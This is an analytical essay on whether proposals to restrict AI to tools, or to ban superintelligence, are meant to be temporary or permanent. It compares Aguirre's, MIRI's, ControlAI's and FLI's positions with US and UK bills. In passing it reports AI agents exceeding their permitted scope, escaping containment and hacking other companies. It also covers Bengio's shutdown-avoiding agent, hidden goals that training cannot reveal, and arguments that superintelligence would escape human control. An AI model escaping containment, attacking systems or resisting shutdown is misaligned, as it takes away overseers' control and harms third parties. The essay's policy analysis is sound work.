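# Restricting AI to tools: permanent settlement or temporary measure?

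## What would a tool-only restriction forbid, and what would it mean for it to end?

A tool-only restriction is a law, or an agreement between states, that permits AI tools but forbids AI systems that are both broadly capable and able to act on their own. People who propose one usually want to keep most of AI's benefits, such as faster medical research, without building machines that could escape human control or take over most human work. The term "tool-only regime" covers any such rules, whether they prohibit general autonomous agents, superintelligent systems or both.

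Proposals to restrict AI to tools differ in how long the restriction would last. Some advocates want time to make more powerful systems safe and would then allow them, while others would never allow them. The difference is easy to miss because a ten-year ban at first forbids the same things as a permanent one.

### Tools and general agents

Tool AI does bounded tasks under human direction and does not pursue open-ended goals of its own. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is a clear example. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and the program returns a predicted three-dimensional shape. It does not choose which protein to study or how to use the result, and it stops once the prediction is done.

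A general agent is a broadly capable AI system that can carry out long tasks autonomously. Suppose a laboratory gives one a research question, a budget and access to its computers on Monday. By Thursday the agent has read the literature, written and run its own code, dropped two approaches that failed, rented more computing time and drafted a paper. Most of the usefulness of such agents, and most of the worry about them, comes from the fact that people choose the goal but not the steps.

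Many systems fall between these two. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sorts them by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. The forbidden systems are those that combine high levels of all three.

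Under this scheme, a tool can be autonomous. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes self-driving cars that perceive their surroundings and navigate without human input, but a car that can only drive is not a general agent. A tool can also be general-purpose. Aguirre counts general-purpose systems of roughly human ability as tools if people can guarantee their control over them. By a guarantee, he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, which engineers in other safety-critical fields already provide. A tool can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, and Aguirre contrasts the chainsaw with a pet tiger.

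Writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for anything from a system that matches an average person at most mental work to one that matches top experts at nearly all of it. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for the latter and points out that no single human would qualify. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Neither term means the same thing as "general agent", because a system might run a project for days and still do half of it worse than a good specialist would. A rule against general agents would therefore take effect at a much lower level of ability than a rule against superintelligence alone, which would leave many general agents legal.

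Whoever drafts the rule also has to separate tools from agents, although the difference is one of degree. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI agents and reported no consensus definition of "agent". Instead, it described characteristics that systems show more of as they become more "agentic". A coding assistant that suggests a line is a tool, and one that takes over a whole software project for a week is not, but the drafters have to decide how to classify the systems in between.

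### Where the idea came from

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on making a future superhuman machine "friendly". His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. The tool then summarises the result for a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can leave out the execution, and Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software allowed this.

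Unlike the later proposals, Karnofsky's was a design recommendation for programmers rather than a call for a law, and it set no limit on ability. His "tool-AGI" could be far more intelligent than any human, so long as it only reported. Aguirre would cap the computation that goes into AI systems, which would presumably rule out the most capable version of Karnofsky's tool, however people used its answers.

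When Karnofsky proposed tool AI, he did not clearly intend it as a final stage, either. He expected a tool-AGI to help researchers work out how to make an agent friendly, and to let them safely test any set of goals they "wished to eventually plug into" one.

The summary is probably the weak point of his scheme. A driver can look at a map and see that a route is silly, but nobody can check a ten-thousand-step plan for a new drug industry that way. A person who follows such a plan on trust has effectively handed over the decision, and a restriction that only requires human approval would still allow this.

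The idea returned as a policy proposal in May 2023, when the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, suggested "banning powerful autonomous AI systems that can act in the world" unless their developers could prove them safe. He proposed instead a system that works like a theoretical physicist who never runs an experiment. One neural network would propose theories that explain the available data, each in proportion to its probability given that data. A second network, which learns from the first, would answer questions by averaging over the theories. Neither network would act, but Bengio acknowledged that the second could direct actions if the "question" contained a goal and a stream of sensor readings. The same trained network can therefore be a tool or an agent depending on what someone connects it to, which makes a tool-only restriction harder to enforce.

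Karnofsky published his critique on LessWrong, and the forum's *Tool AI* topic page now lists Bengio's proposal beside it. By early 2025 the demand was appearing in paper titles, such as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, and Aguirre had turned it into a programme of legal and technical limits. It has since found broader support. More than 900 people, including Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, they hold that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems. That wording allows a good deal of delegation, so a signature is stronger evidence of support for human control in general than for a ban on general agents.

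### Alignment and FLOP

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system may still pursue something else. Bengio gives the example of an agent whose goal is to cure cancer. The agent has to come up with its own subgoals, and most of them are harmless, but avoiding being switched off would also serve the goal, even if nobody asked for it.

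Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, but Aguirre stresses that this reveals little about a system's goals. A system that behaves well under observation might have the intended goals, or it might have others that happen to produce the same behaviour for now, and it is extremely hard to tell which from outside. He adds that systems can be "aligned" to different parties. One might obey its user in everything, while another might refuse orders that would hurt other people.

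Tool AI is appealing because it seems to get around the alignment problem. Bengio reasons that if a system can be useful without acting, people can have those benefits before anyone has solved alignment. Progress on alignment is therefore an obvious candidate for justifying an end to the restriction, though perhaps not the only one. Aguirre thinks many of the dangers, including extreme concentration of power, would remain even if the technical problem were solved.

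Many proposals set their limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total measures how much computation a training run used. Aguirre put the leading models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would take around a billion years to do that many.

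Regulators can plausibly count the FLOP used in training, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But this count is an indirect measure of what a tool-only regime is meant to control. More computation generally yields a more capable model, though better methods can reach the same ability with less. The count also contains almost no information about autonomy. Programmers can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, without changing the FLOP count of its original training run, by adding "scaffolding", software that passes the model's outputs to other programs and feeds the results back.

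### Four things people call a pause or a ban

*Slowing development* means delaying general agents without forbidding anything outright. Governments might do this through heavier liability, compulsory testing or a tax on computation. One large country can cause some delay on its own. Development continues throughout, so no ban has to be lifted later.

*A restriction with an end date* does stop something. For example, a law might ban anyone from building or running a general agent before 1 January 2037. Lawyers call such a provision a sunset clause, because the rule lapses on that date unless the legislature renews it. Everyone can tell when the date has come, but the date is unrelated to whether the danger has passed.

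*A restriction with exit conditions* stays in full force until a specified condition is met, rather than until a set date. Bengio's "unless proven safe" is an early and very condensed example. Such a condition ties the end of the rule to the reason for having it, but somebody must judge whether it has been met, and it may turn out that nobody can ever meet it.

*A permanent prohibition* is meant never to end, so it needs a different kind of argument from the others. The fact that we do not yet know how to align these systems cannot justify it, because we might learn. Its defenders need a reason that would still hold if we did, for instance that humans should never hand the direction of their civilisation to something else, however well it behaved.

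In everyday usage, "pause" can mean any of the first three and "ban" any of the last three, so two people who both support "a pause on AGI" may disagree about nearly everything that should happen after the first year.

The word "indefinite" also causes much confusion. An indefinite restriction is just one without an end date. Most ordinary laws are indefinite in this sense, and legislatures often repeal them. Bengio's rule would be indefinite, since it names no date, but it is plainly not permanent. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule at set times but leaves it in force if they decide nothing, so a rule with such a clause could also end in five years or in five hundred.

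A rule with no end date can still be repealed. Suppose there were a 5% chance each year that governments would repeal an indefinite ban. The ban would last 20 years on average and have about an 8% chance of surviving for 50. At 1% a year, the average would be 100 years and the chance of surviving for 50 would be about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, and the real chance would surely vary from year to year, but they show why the text of a rule is a poor guide to how long it will last. The intentions behind it are a poor guide too, because a later government can repeal a ban that was meant to be permanent, and a temporary measure can stay in force after everyone who voted for it has died.

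"Ending" the restriction could also mean several things. Governments could repeal it all at once, or raise a computation limit in steps. Under a rule like Bengio's, they could keep the general prohibition but allow individual systems whose developers had proved them safe, much as drug regulators approve individual medicines. The restriction could also end in practice without anyone deciding to end it, if companies or states built general agents while the rule was still law.

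### A restriction adopted now

When Karnofsky wrote, general agents were hypothetical. Even in March 2025, Aguirre could describe most released systems as unable to carry out complex plans that demanded high accuracy. He explained that long tasks are hard because errors multiply. If nobody catches the mistakes, a task of 20 steps needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time, and a task of 200 steps needs about 99.7%.

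That description is now out of date. In late 2026 general agents work for hours without help, and some have acted outside the scope that their developers permitted. They still fall short of superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would stop a line of research but leave today's products in place. A ban on general agents would have to go further. It could forbid stronger agents while letting existing ones run, or it could withdraw systems that people already use and companies already sell. Such a ban is easier to argue for now that some agents have exceeded their permitted scope, but the existing users and revenue make it harder to adopt and maintain.

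Any tool-only regime raises the questions of whether and when the restriction should end, and whether it could last until then. Someone might believe that general agents should wait until alignment is solved, but also that no ban would last that long. Supporters of a permanent ban also have to consider whether it could last, because a ban that fails in its fifteenth year is temporary in effect, even if it was meant to be permanent.

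## Which proposals say "not yet" and which say "never"?

Among the main proposals to ban or delay the most powerful AI, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is permanent by its sponsors' own account. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. A British bill has no end date or exit condition. The other proposals leave open a way to build such AI later, which some of their authors plainly hope will happen, though others would be content if it never did.

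Most of the proposals focus on restricting superintelligence. They restrict general agents only indirectly, by limiting computation or forbidding particular abilities, so a single proposal can restrict superintelligence permanently and less capable agents temporarily.

### Proposals that postpone superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan in July 2026 that aims to reach superintelligence eventually. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would go on "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence". Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

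This plan slows development without forbidding it. Its target date for the arrival of superintelligence is 2040, but no rule lapses then. Its authors also doubt that people can prevent superintelligence for good, which gives them little reason to support a permanent ban.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter limits for the meantime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². This would make it illegal to train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more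 than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these high-end AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

Despite all this, MIRI's proposal is a postponement, as the word "premature" in its title suggests. It would hold back superintelligence "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which MIRI thinks could take decades. Its limit is one-tenth of the threshold for the temporary pause in the American bill, so a strict proposal is not necessarily a permanent one.

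*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is harder to classify as "not yet" or "never". In the first of its three phases, countries pass laws that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They then build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states. In the last phase, scientists work on the foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

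The 20 years is an estimate of how long the first set of measures would hold if governments carried them out properly, not a sunset clause. ControlAI also writes of solving the problem for "at least 20 years". The last phase clearly includes very powerful AI, but transformative AI under human control need not be superintelligence. The plan is a "not yet" for transformative AI and leaves open whether superintelligence would ever be allowed.

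### What "not lifted before" commits its signatories to

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people have signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in" (full wording in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

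These are necessary conditions for lifting the ban. The signatories have not agreed that they are sufficient. A university that admits nobody without a school diploma does not thereby admit everyone who has one. In logical notation, let L stand for "governments lift the ban", S for the scientific consensus and P for the public support. The Statement asserts

L → (S ∧ P),

which means that if governments lift the ban, both conditions hold. It does not assert the reverse,

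(S ∧ P) → L,

which would oblige governments to lift the ban once both conditions held. A ban that lasts for ever satisfies the first formula, because L never becomes true. Someone who wants "never" can therefore sign in good conscience next to someone who hopes to lift the ban in ten years.

The signatories' comments suggest that this has happened. Bengio explains what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that the proposal is a ban "in the usual sense" and compares it to an ordinary demand for adequate safety measures. But the actor Stephen Fry thinks that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody can meet the first condition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and a proof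 of safety would presumably not answer his moral objection.

Paraphrases tend to lose the distinction. Hardin's announcement describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", and Scher and colleagues also write "until" when they summarise the Statement. A reader could easily take "until" to mean that the prohibition will end once the condition is met, but the signatories never promised that.

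In the institute's poll of Americans, released with the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is evidence of support for a conditional ban, but we can infer very little from it about how many of those people would want a permanent one.

### Aguirre's position

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how such agreements might end. Finke cites Aguirre's 2023 essay for the view that it is advisable "to never develop certain levels of AI capability", and infers that an agreement based on this view should contain no condition for relaxing its limits.

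In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) left open the possibility of building superhuman general-purpose AI one day. If some benefits turn out to need such systems, he wrote in the essay's summary, "we can always choose, as a species, to develop them later". He would want people to judge the systems safe first, preferably with proof. Other passages sound more permanent. Aguirre wrote of building these systems, "Not now, perhaps not ever," proposed an "indefinite hard limit" on computation, and compared the choice to humanity's refusal to pursue human cloning.

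He kept this position in 2025. *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, calls on humanity to close the gates to both AGI and superintelligence. It then allows that people might decide to go further, "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue", and describes this as an option that "continues to be ours to pursue". The decision is a separate step, so people could still decline even with the guarantees in place and the dialogue finished.

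Aguirre's stance is therefore "not yet, and perhaps never". Finke cites no one else for "never", so with this correction the paper has no example of that position. Its broader observation, that most of the proposed restrictions are meant to end, fits these texts well.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced the American bill on 3 September 2026 as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, though the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the same day that Sanders had introduced it. He introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions went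 to committee.

The bill has not become law. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive this one when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Its prospects have changed somewhat since September because the Democrats won both chambers in November.

The bill's permanent part would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released with the announcement, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the version they introduced, a system must surpass human abilities across most fields or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. An AI system roughly as good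 as people at many kinds of work would have met the first definition, but it would probably face only the pause under the second.

The permanent ban may still cover systems less capable than superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Some current agents have broken into other companies' systems, so a strict regulator could apply this ban to existing products. The planned Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might allow developers to make those products legal again.

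The temporary part covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the department's head would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. They would then need federal approval for each deployment.

Here the condition does appear to be sufficient. Once the staff and the rules are in place, the general pause ends, whether or not anyone has made progress on alignment. It is hard to say how many months "temporary" means, because that depends on how quickly a government can set up a new department. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would prolong the pause.

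### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, contains no expiry date or procedure for repeal. It requires many reviews, but none of them covers the ban itself. The Home Secretary would have to carry out an annual review of the register of companies that supply computing power and a six-monthly review of the evidence behind the required precautions. Emergency orders to particular developers would last at most six months unless the Home Secretary renewed them.

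The Home Secretary could use regulations only to tighten the rules, by adding to the lists of restricted resources, skills and research goals that might lead to superintelligence. Lifting the prohibition on superintelligence would require a new Act of Parliament.

Two details suggest that the drafters did not intend to permit superintelligence once it was safe. A defendant could not plead that the work was intended to bring benefits "of any kind". And when a court considered whether a developer had been reckless, it would give no credit for extra precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system rather than to prevent one. Ordinary alignment research seems to be among the precautions that would get no credit.

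The British definition could allow some highly intelligent systems that the American one would ban. Under the American bill, a system that surpassed people across most fields would be illegal however obediently it behaved. Under the British bill, a system counts as superintelligence only if it could cause serious damage to national security because it can override or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. If engineers could show that a highly intelligent system lacked that capability, it might fall outside the ban without any change in the law. They would struggle to build it legally, however, because the bill also criminalises automated AI research. A further requirement, aimed at general agents, is that developers prevent material improvements in skills such as manipulation and cyberattack where a system can exercise them without meaningful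 human direction.

The lack of an exit condition is not unusual. Finke looked at eight international agreements or sets of agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. The British bill is best described as indefinite, though some of its features are closer to "never". ControlAI may well regard it as part of the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, in which countries would pass preventive laws immediately.

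| Proposal | What it forbids | Stated duration | Stated exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Close the Gates*, 2023 (Aguirre) | Training or running neural networks beyond computation limits | "Indefinite" | People may choose to go further once they judge it safe |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 (Keep the Future Human) | Full AGI and superintelligence | No date | Safety guarantees, global dialogue and a decision to proceed |
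| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 (Hardin) | Developing superintelligence | No date | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in; no promise to lift it then |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developing superintelligence | Measures that should hold for at least 20 years | Later work towards transformative AI under human control |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | "Potentially decades" | When developers can build superintelligence safely |
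| AI Futures plan, 2026 (Axios) | No outright ban; an agreed slowdown | Until 2040 | Gradual scaling up to superintelligence |
| US bill: ban (The Standard) | Superintelligence and some precursor systems | Permanent | None |
| US bill: pause (The Standard) | Developing systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Temporary, no date | A staffed department with safety rules in place |
| UK bill (ControlAI) | Superintelligence and automated AI research | No date | None |

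### Reasons for "never"

The most common argument for a permanent ban is that nobody could control a superintelligence. Aguirre argues that companies are competing to build more capable general systems, and that each generation attracts money and talent for the next and helps with the technical work. He sees nothing that would slow this cycle before AI matches human experts. Much stronger systems would soon follow, because developers could run many copies in parallel at high speed, and the copies could share what they learn far more efficiently than people do. These systems would outperform whole institutions and would be better at theoretical physics, for example, than all the world's physicists working together. Aguirre concludes that human organisations would "almost certainly" be unable to control them. The outcome might be good or bad for humanity, but people would no longer decide it.

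Most of these steps are forecasts about what companies will build, and one can accept all of them without accepting the conclusion about control. That conclusion also has a stronger and a weaker version. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how" to keep superintelligent AI under human control. This is a claim about present knowledge, and recent events support it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* recounts that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company. If developers cannot contain today's agents, there is little reason to trust them with much stronger ones.

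A permanent ban needs the stronger claim that control is impossible in principle. The intuition is that an overseer has to judge actions, and people cannot judge the actions of something that outthinks them in every field. One reply is that checking can be much easier than doing. A person who could never have found a mathematical proof can still run a simple program that verifies it. Finke describes a research agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that would use this by extracting the algorithms inside a neural network and proving that they meet safety requirements. It is still only an agenda and may fail. But an impossibility claim has to cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of yet, and incidents with current systems cannot establish that. Aguirre thinks the case against control is very strong but still keeps the later option open.

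If AI really is impossible to control, a ban that lasts until it is controllable would also last forever, unless the people applying that condition wrongly decided it had been met. Uncontrollability alone therefore supports a permanent ban mainly as insurance against that mistake.

A second case for "never" implies that even a perfectly safe superintelligence would be wrong to build. In an October 2026 column for *The Atlantic*, which Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian, Sanders attacked the view, common among technology leaders, that humanity is a stage on the way to something better. He contrasted Elon Musk's description of people as a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence with Pope Leo XIV's teaching that nothing must ever replace or surpass humanity. Aguirre has a similar worry that even in the best outcomes, where machines would think,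 plan and decide for people, "We would be spoiled, but spoiled children."

No technical result would remove the objection based on dignity, but people disagree about what dignity requires. Some would feel diminished by a machine that surpassed them at everything, while others would see it as they see a very good doctor. It is also not obvious why one generation should settle the question for all later ones. Someone who raises this objection could reasonably ask for a public vote instead of a permanent ban.

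A more practical argument for a ban with no end date is that it is politically clear. Sen. Bernie Sanders can state his demand in one line, and a company that wants to build superintelligence has no date to wait for. Finke notes that developers who expected a fixed time limit to lapse could spend those years preparing, then concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. The bill's supporters also distrust conditional promises. Sanders's office lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems outran their safeguards, and complains that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them. OpenAI now describes raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. To someone who distrusts the companies, that will look like another condition the companies would get to interpret.

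### Reasons for "not yet"

The main argument on the other side is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. Aguirre argues that people who decline to build superintelligence can still build it later, but once they have built it there is "very unlikely to be any going back". This is a strong argument for waiting, but not for promising to wait forever, which would give up the option that waiting preserves.

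Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban, so in practice the two kinds of ban differ in what it takes to lift them. People who want to go further can try to meet a conditional ban's test, but to end a permanent ban they have to persuade a legislature to reverse a principle, with no agreed standard for what would count as a good reason. Whether that extra obstacle is desirable depends mostly on whether one is more afraid of lifting the ban too early or of never lifting it.

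"Not yet" also attracts more allies. The Statement's signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who probably disagree about how humans and machines should ultimately relate. The permanent ban has met with less enthusiasm, even among groups worried about superintelligence. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for acting but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. The comparison is imperfect, because the bill also contains criminal penalties and an immediate pause, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than endorsing a law.

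Some of the bill's supporters give reasons that would justify only a temporary ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, who endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Both could support the same law as Sanders for now but disagree with him later if the risk fell.

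The Statement's wording lets people who want superintelligence eventually and people who reject it outright support the same ban, but only until its conditions are met. If scientists reached the required consensus and the public came to support superintelligence, Bengio would have little obvious reason to keep the ban, whereas Moore would still consider the machines immoral.

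## Could a tool-only world be good enough to keep?

If tools could give people most of what they hope for from AI, people would lose little under a permanent restriction and wouldn't need to argue about when to lift it. The evidence suggests that tools could deliver a great deal for several decades. The evidence for longer periods is weaker, partly because the most detailed account of a world without general agents relies on services that a strict regime would forbid.

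### Aguirre's claim

In 2023 Aguirre wrote that humanity can get "nearly all of the benefits we really want from AI" from systems within his computation limits. One of his reasons is that people have barely begun to use existing models. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist and former DeepMind researcher, who thought models no larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" if developers kept refining them. Webb's estimate supports a long wait better than a permanent stop, because it covers only a few decades.

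Aguirre then lists nine things that people hope to get from superhuman AI. He sees cures for disease, an end to ageing and new energy sources such as fusion as almost purely good. He thinks genetic upgrades, molecular manufacturing, mind uploading and exotic physics would be about as double-edged as AI itself. In his view, superhuman advice and planning would amount to machines telling people what to do. He expects that tools could deliver many of the nine, "albeit likely more slowly".

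A lot depends on the words "really want". Aguirre has reservations about six of the nine prizes, and someone who badly wants to upload their mind could accept all his technical arguments and still find a tool-only world disappointing.

Aguirre would build composite systems instead of general agents. A developer might spend half of the permitted computation on training a model to roughly human-level general ability, and the other half on making it superhuman in one narrow field. Several such models would pass work to each other in plain language, so people could check what each one was doing and why. No single component would be both very general and superhuman, although the whole system might be. Aguirre concedes that such a system may take more work to build and be less powerful than one giant model. He sees the computation limit as a remedy because it would keep the giant model off the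 market.

In *Keep the Future Human* he adds a government "Apollo project" to pay for security features on chips, mathematical proofs that an AI system has a working off-switch, and AI tools for scientists. He also wants AI assistants to have a legal duty to put users' interests first. He expects workers to do better with tools than alongside general agents, citing modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise while AI automates parts of jobs, then collapse once it replaces whole workers.

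Even people who like the idea of a tool-only world tend to see it as temporary. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, consulted thirteen people, including Aguirre and Korinek, for a scenario about a tool-only future. Nearly every expert it interviewed preferred that future, "at least for the near term". A member of the project later said the experts saw it as "mostly interim" and might have reacted differently to a world "locked in forever".

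### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler gave a broader reason to think people could do without general agents. He argued that people value AI for the work it does, and that many bounded services could together do everything expected of a general agent. He called this "Comprehensive AI Services".

His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned one text into another. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate, so a system can know a great deal without having long-term plans.

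Nobody could build a service for every task in advance, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operations. One AI system turns the request into a specification and asks the staff about anything unclear. Others propose designs, build one and test it. Once the hospital is using the scheduler, another system monitors it and collects complaints for the next version. The scheduler contains none of these development systems and cannot redesign itself.

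The general agent that Drexler's opponents imagined would do all these jobs inside one opaque, self-modifying system. He thinks such a system would be harder to build but would offer "no compelling value". Separate services are also easier to check, because engineers can test each component alone, limit its memory and use rival systems to find each other's mistakes.

The argument is partly true by definition. Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, so no agent could offer anything that comprehensive services lacked. Whether separate services can work together that well remains open. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a similar "society" of domain-specific systems, which might have many of AGI's useful properties if it covered enough domains, resolved conflicts among its specialists and transferred information between them.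 Those conditions are demanding, and a system that met all of them would be hard to tell from a general one.

Drexler may also have underestimated the demand for agents. An investor who wants a machine to make money by any legal means it can find is not asking for a particular service. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that much of the value of advanced AI comes from letting the system find the best way to do a task, perhaps one that nobody has thought of.

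The biggest difficulty for a tool-only regime, though, is that Drexler's services would eventually reach superintelligent levels of ability, and would do so by automating AI research, which the British bill would make a crime. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought that people would probably build AGI "unless actively prevented". If he is right, people can do without agents, but that doesn't mean they can do without superintelligent abilities. Aguirre's composites raise the same problem on a smaller scale. He acknowledges that enough well-connected networks might add up to superhuman general AI, though he expects it to be easier to manage than a single giant model.

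Drexler later reviewed his predictions in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", but that technologies based on large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. The divergence matters here because companies now tend to train one broad model and adapt it to thousands of uses, so separate services can share the same underlying system.

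### What narrow and general systems have achieved

AlphaFold is the best evidence of what narrow tools can do. Over several decades, experimenters had worked out the structures of roughly 100,000 different proteins, often spending months or years on one. Google DeepMind and its partners have since published predicted structures for more than 200 million. A later version of AlphaFold also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drug-like molecules. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

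All this took very little computation. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took one 100,000th of the computation used to train GPT-4, which works out to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the proposals, would let a laboratory do a training run of that size without approval.

But protein folding suited a narrow system unusually well. The question was precise, researchers could score every answer, and decades of experiments had supplied the training data. Aguirre himself says that developers can probably train a machine for any task they can specify precisely. Much of science is working out what the task is, and a broad model has a clear advantage there.

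The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a fairly direct comparison between specialised systems and general models. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours. General models have since gone well beyond school mathematics.

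Here the specialised tools did most of what the general model did, but more slowly and with more human help. The general model also needed little autonomy, since people chose the problems and Gemini returned proofs that people could check. A regime that restricted only autonomy could allow this kind of use, but one that capped computation might not.

Software development depends more on autonomy. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* quotes Anthropic's 2025 claim that its coding agent, Claude Code, could work for several hours on tasks with "thousands of steps". Anthropic was describing its own product, but long unsupervised coding sessions have since become common.

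A programmer with a tool that only makes suggestions could, in principle, take the same steps. But if a task has 3,000 steps and the programmer spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking alone would take 25 hours, or about three working days. That might be worth the time for an important program, but many smaller programs would never get written. The programmer would also be tempted to approve steps in batches without reading them.

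These cases suggest that tools can match general systems when people can state the problem and check the answer with little effort. A tool-only rule gives up much more when the work consists of thousands of small decisions.

### What tools would leave unsolved

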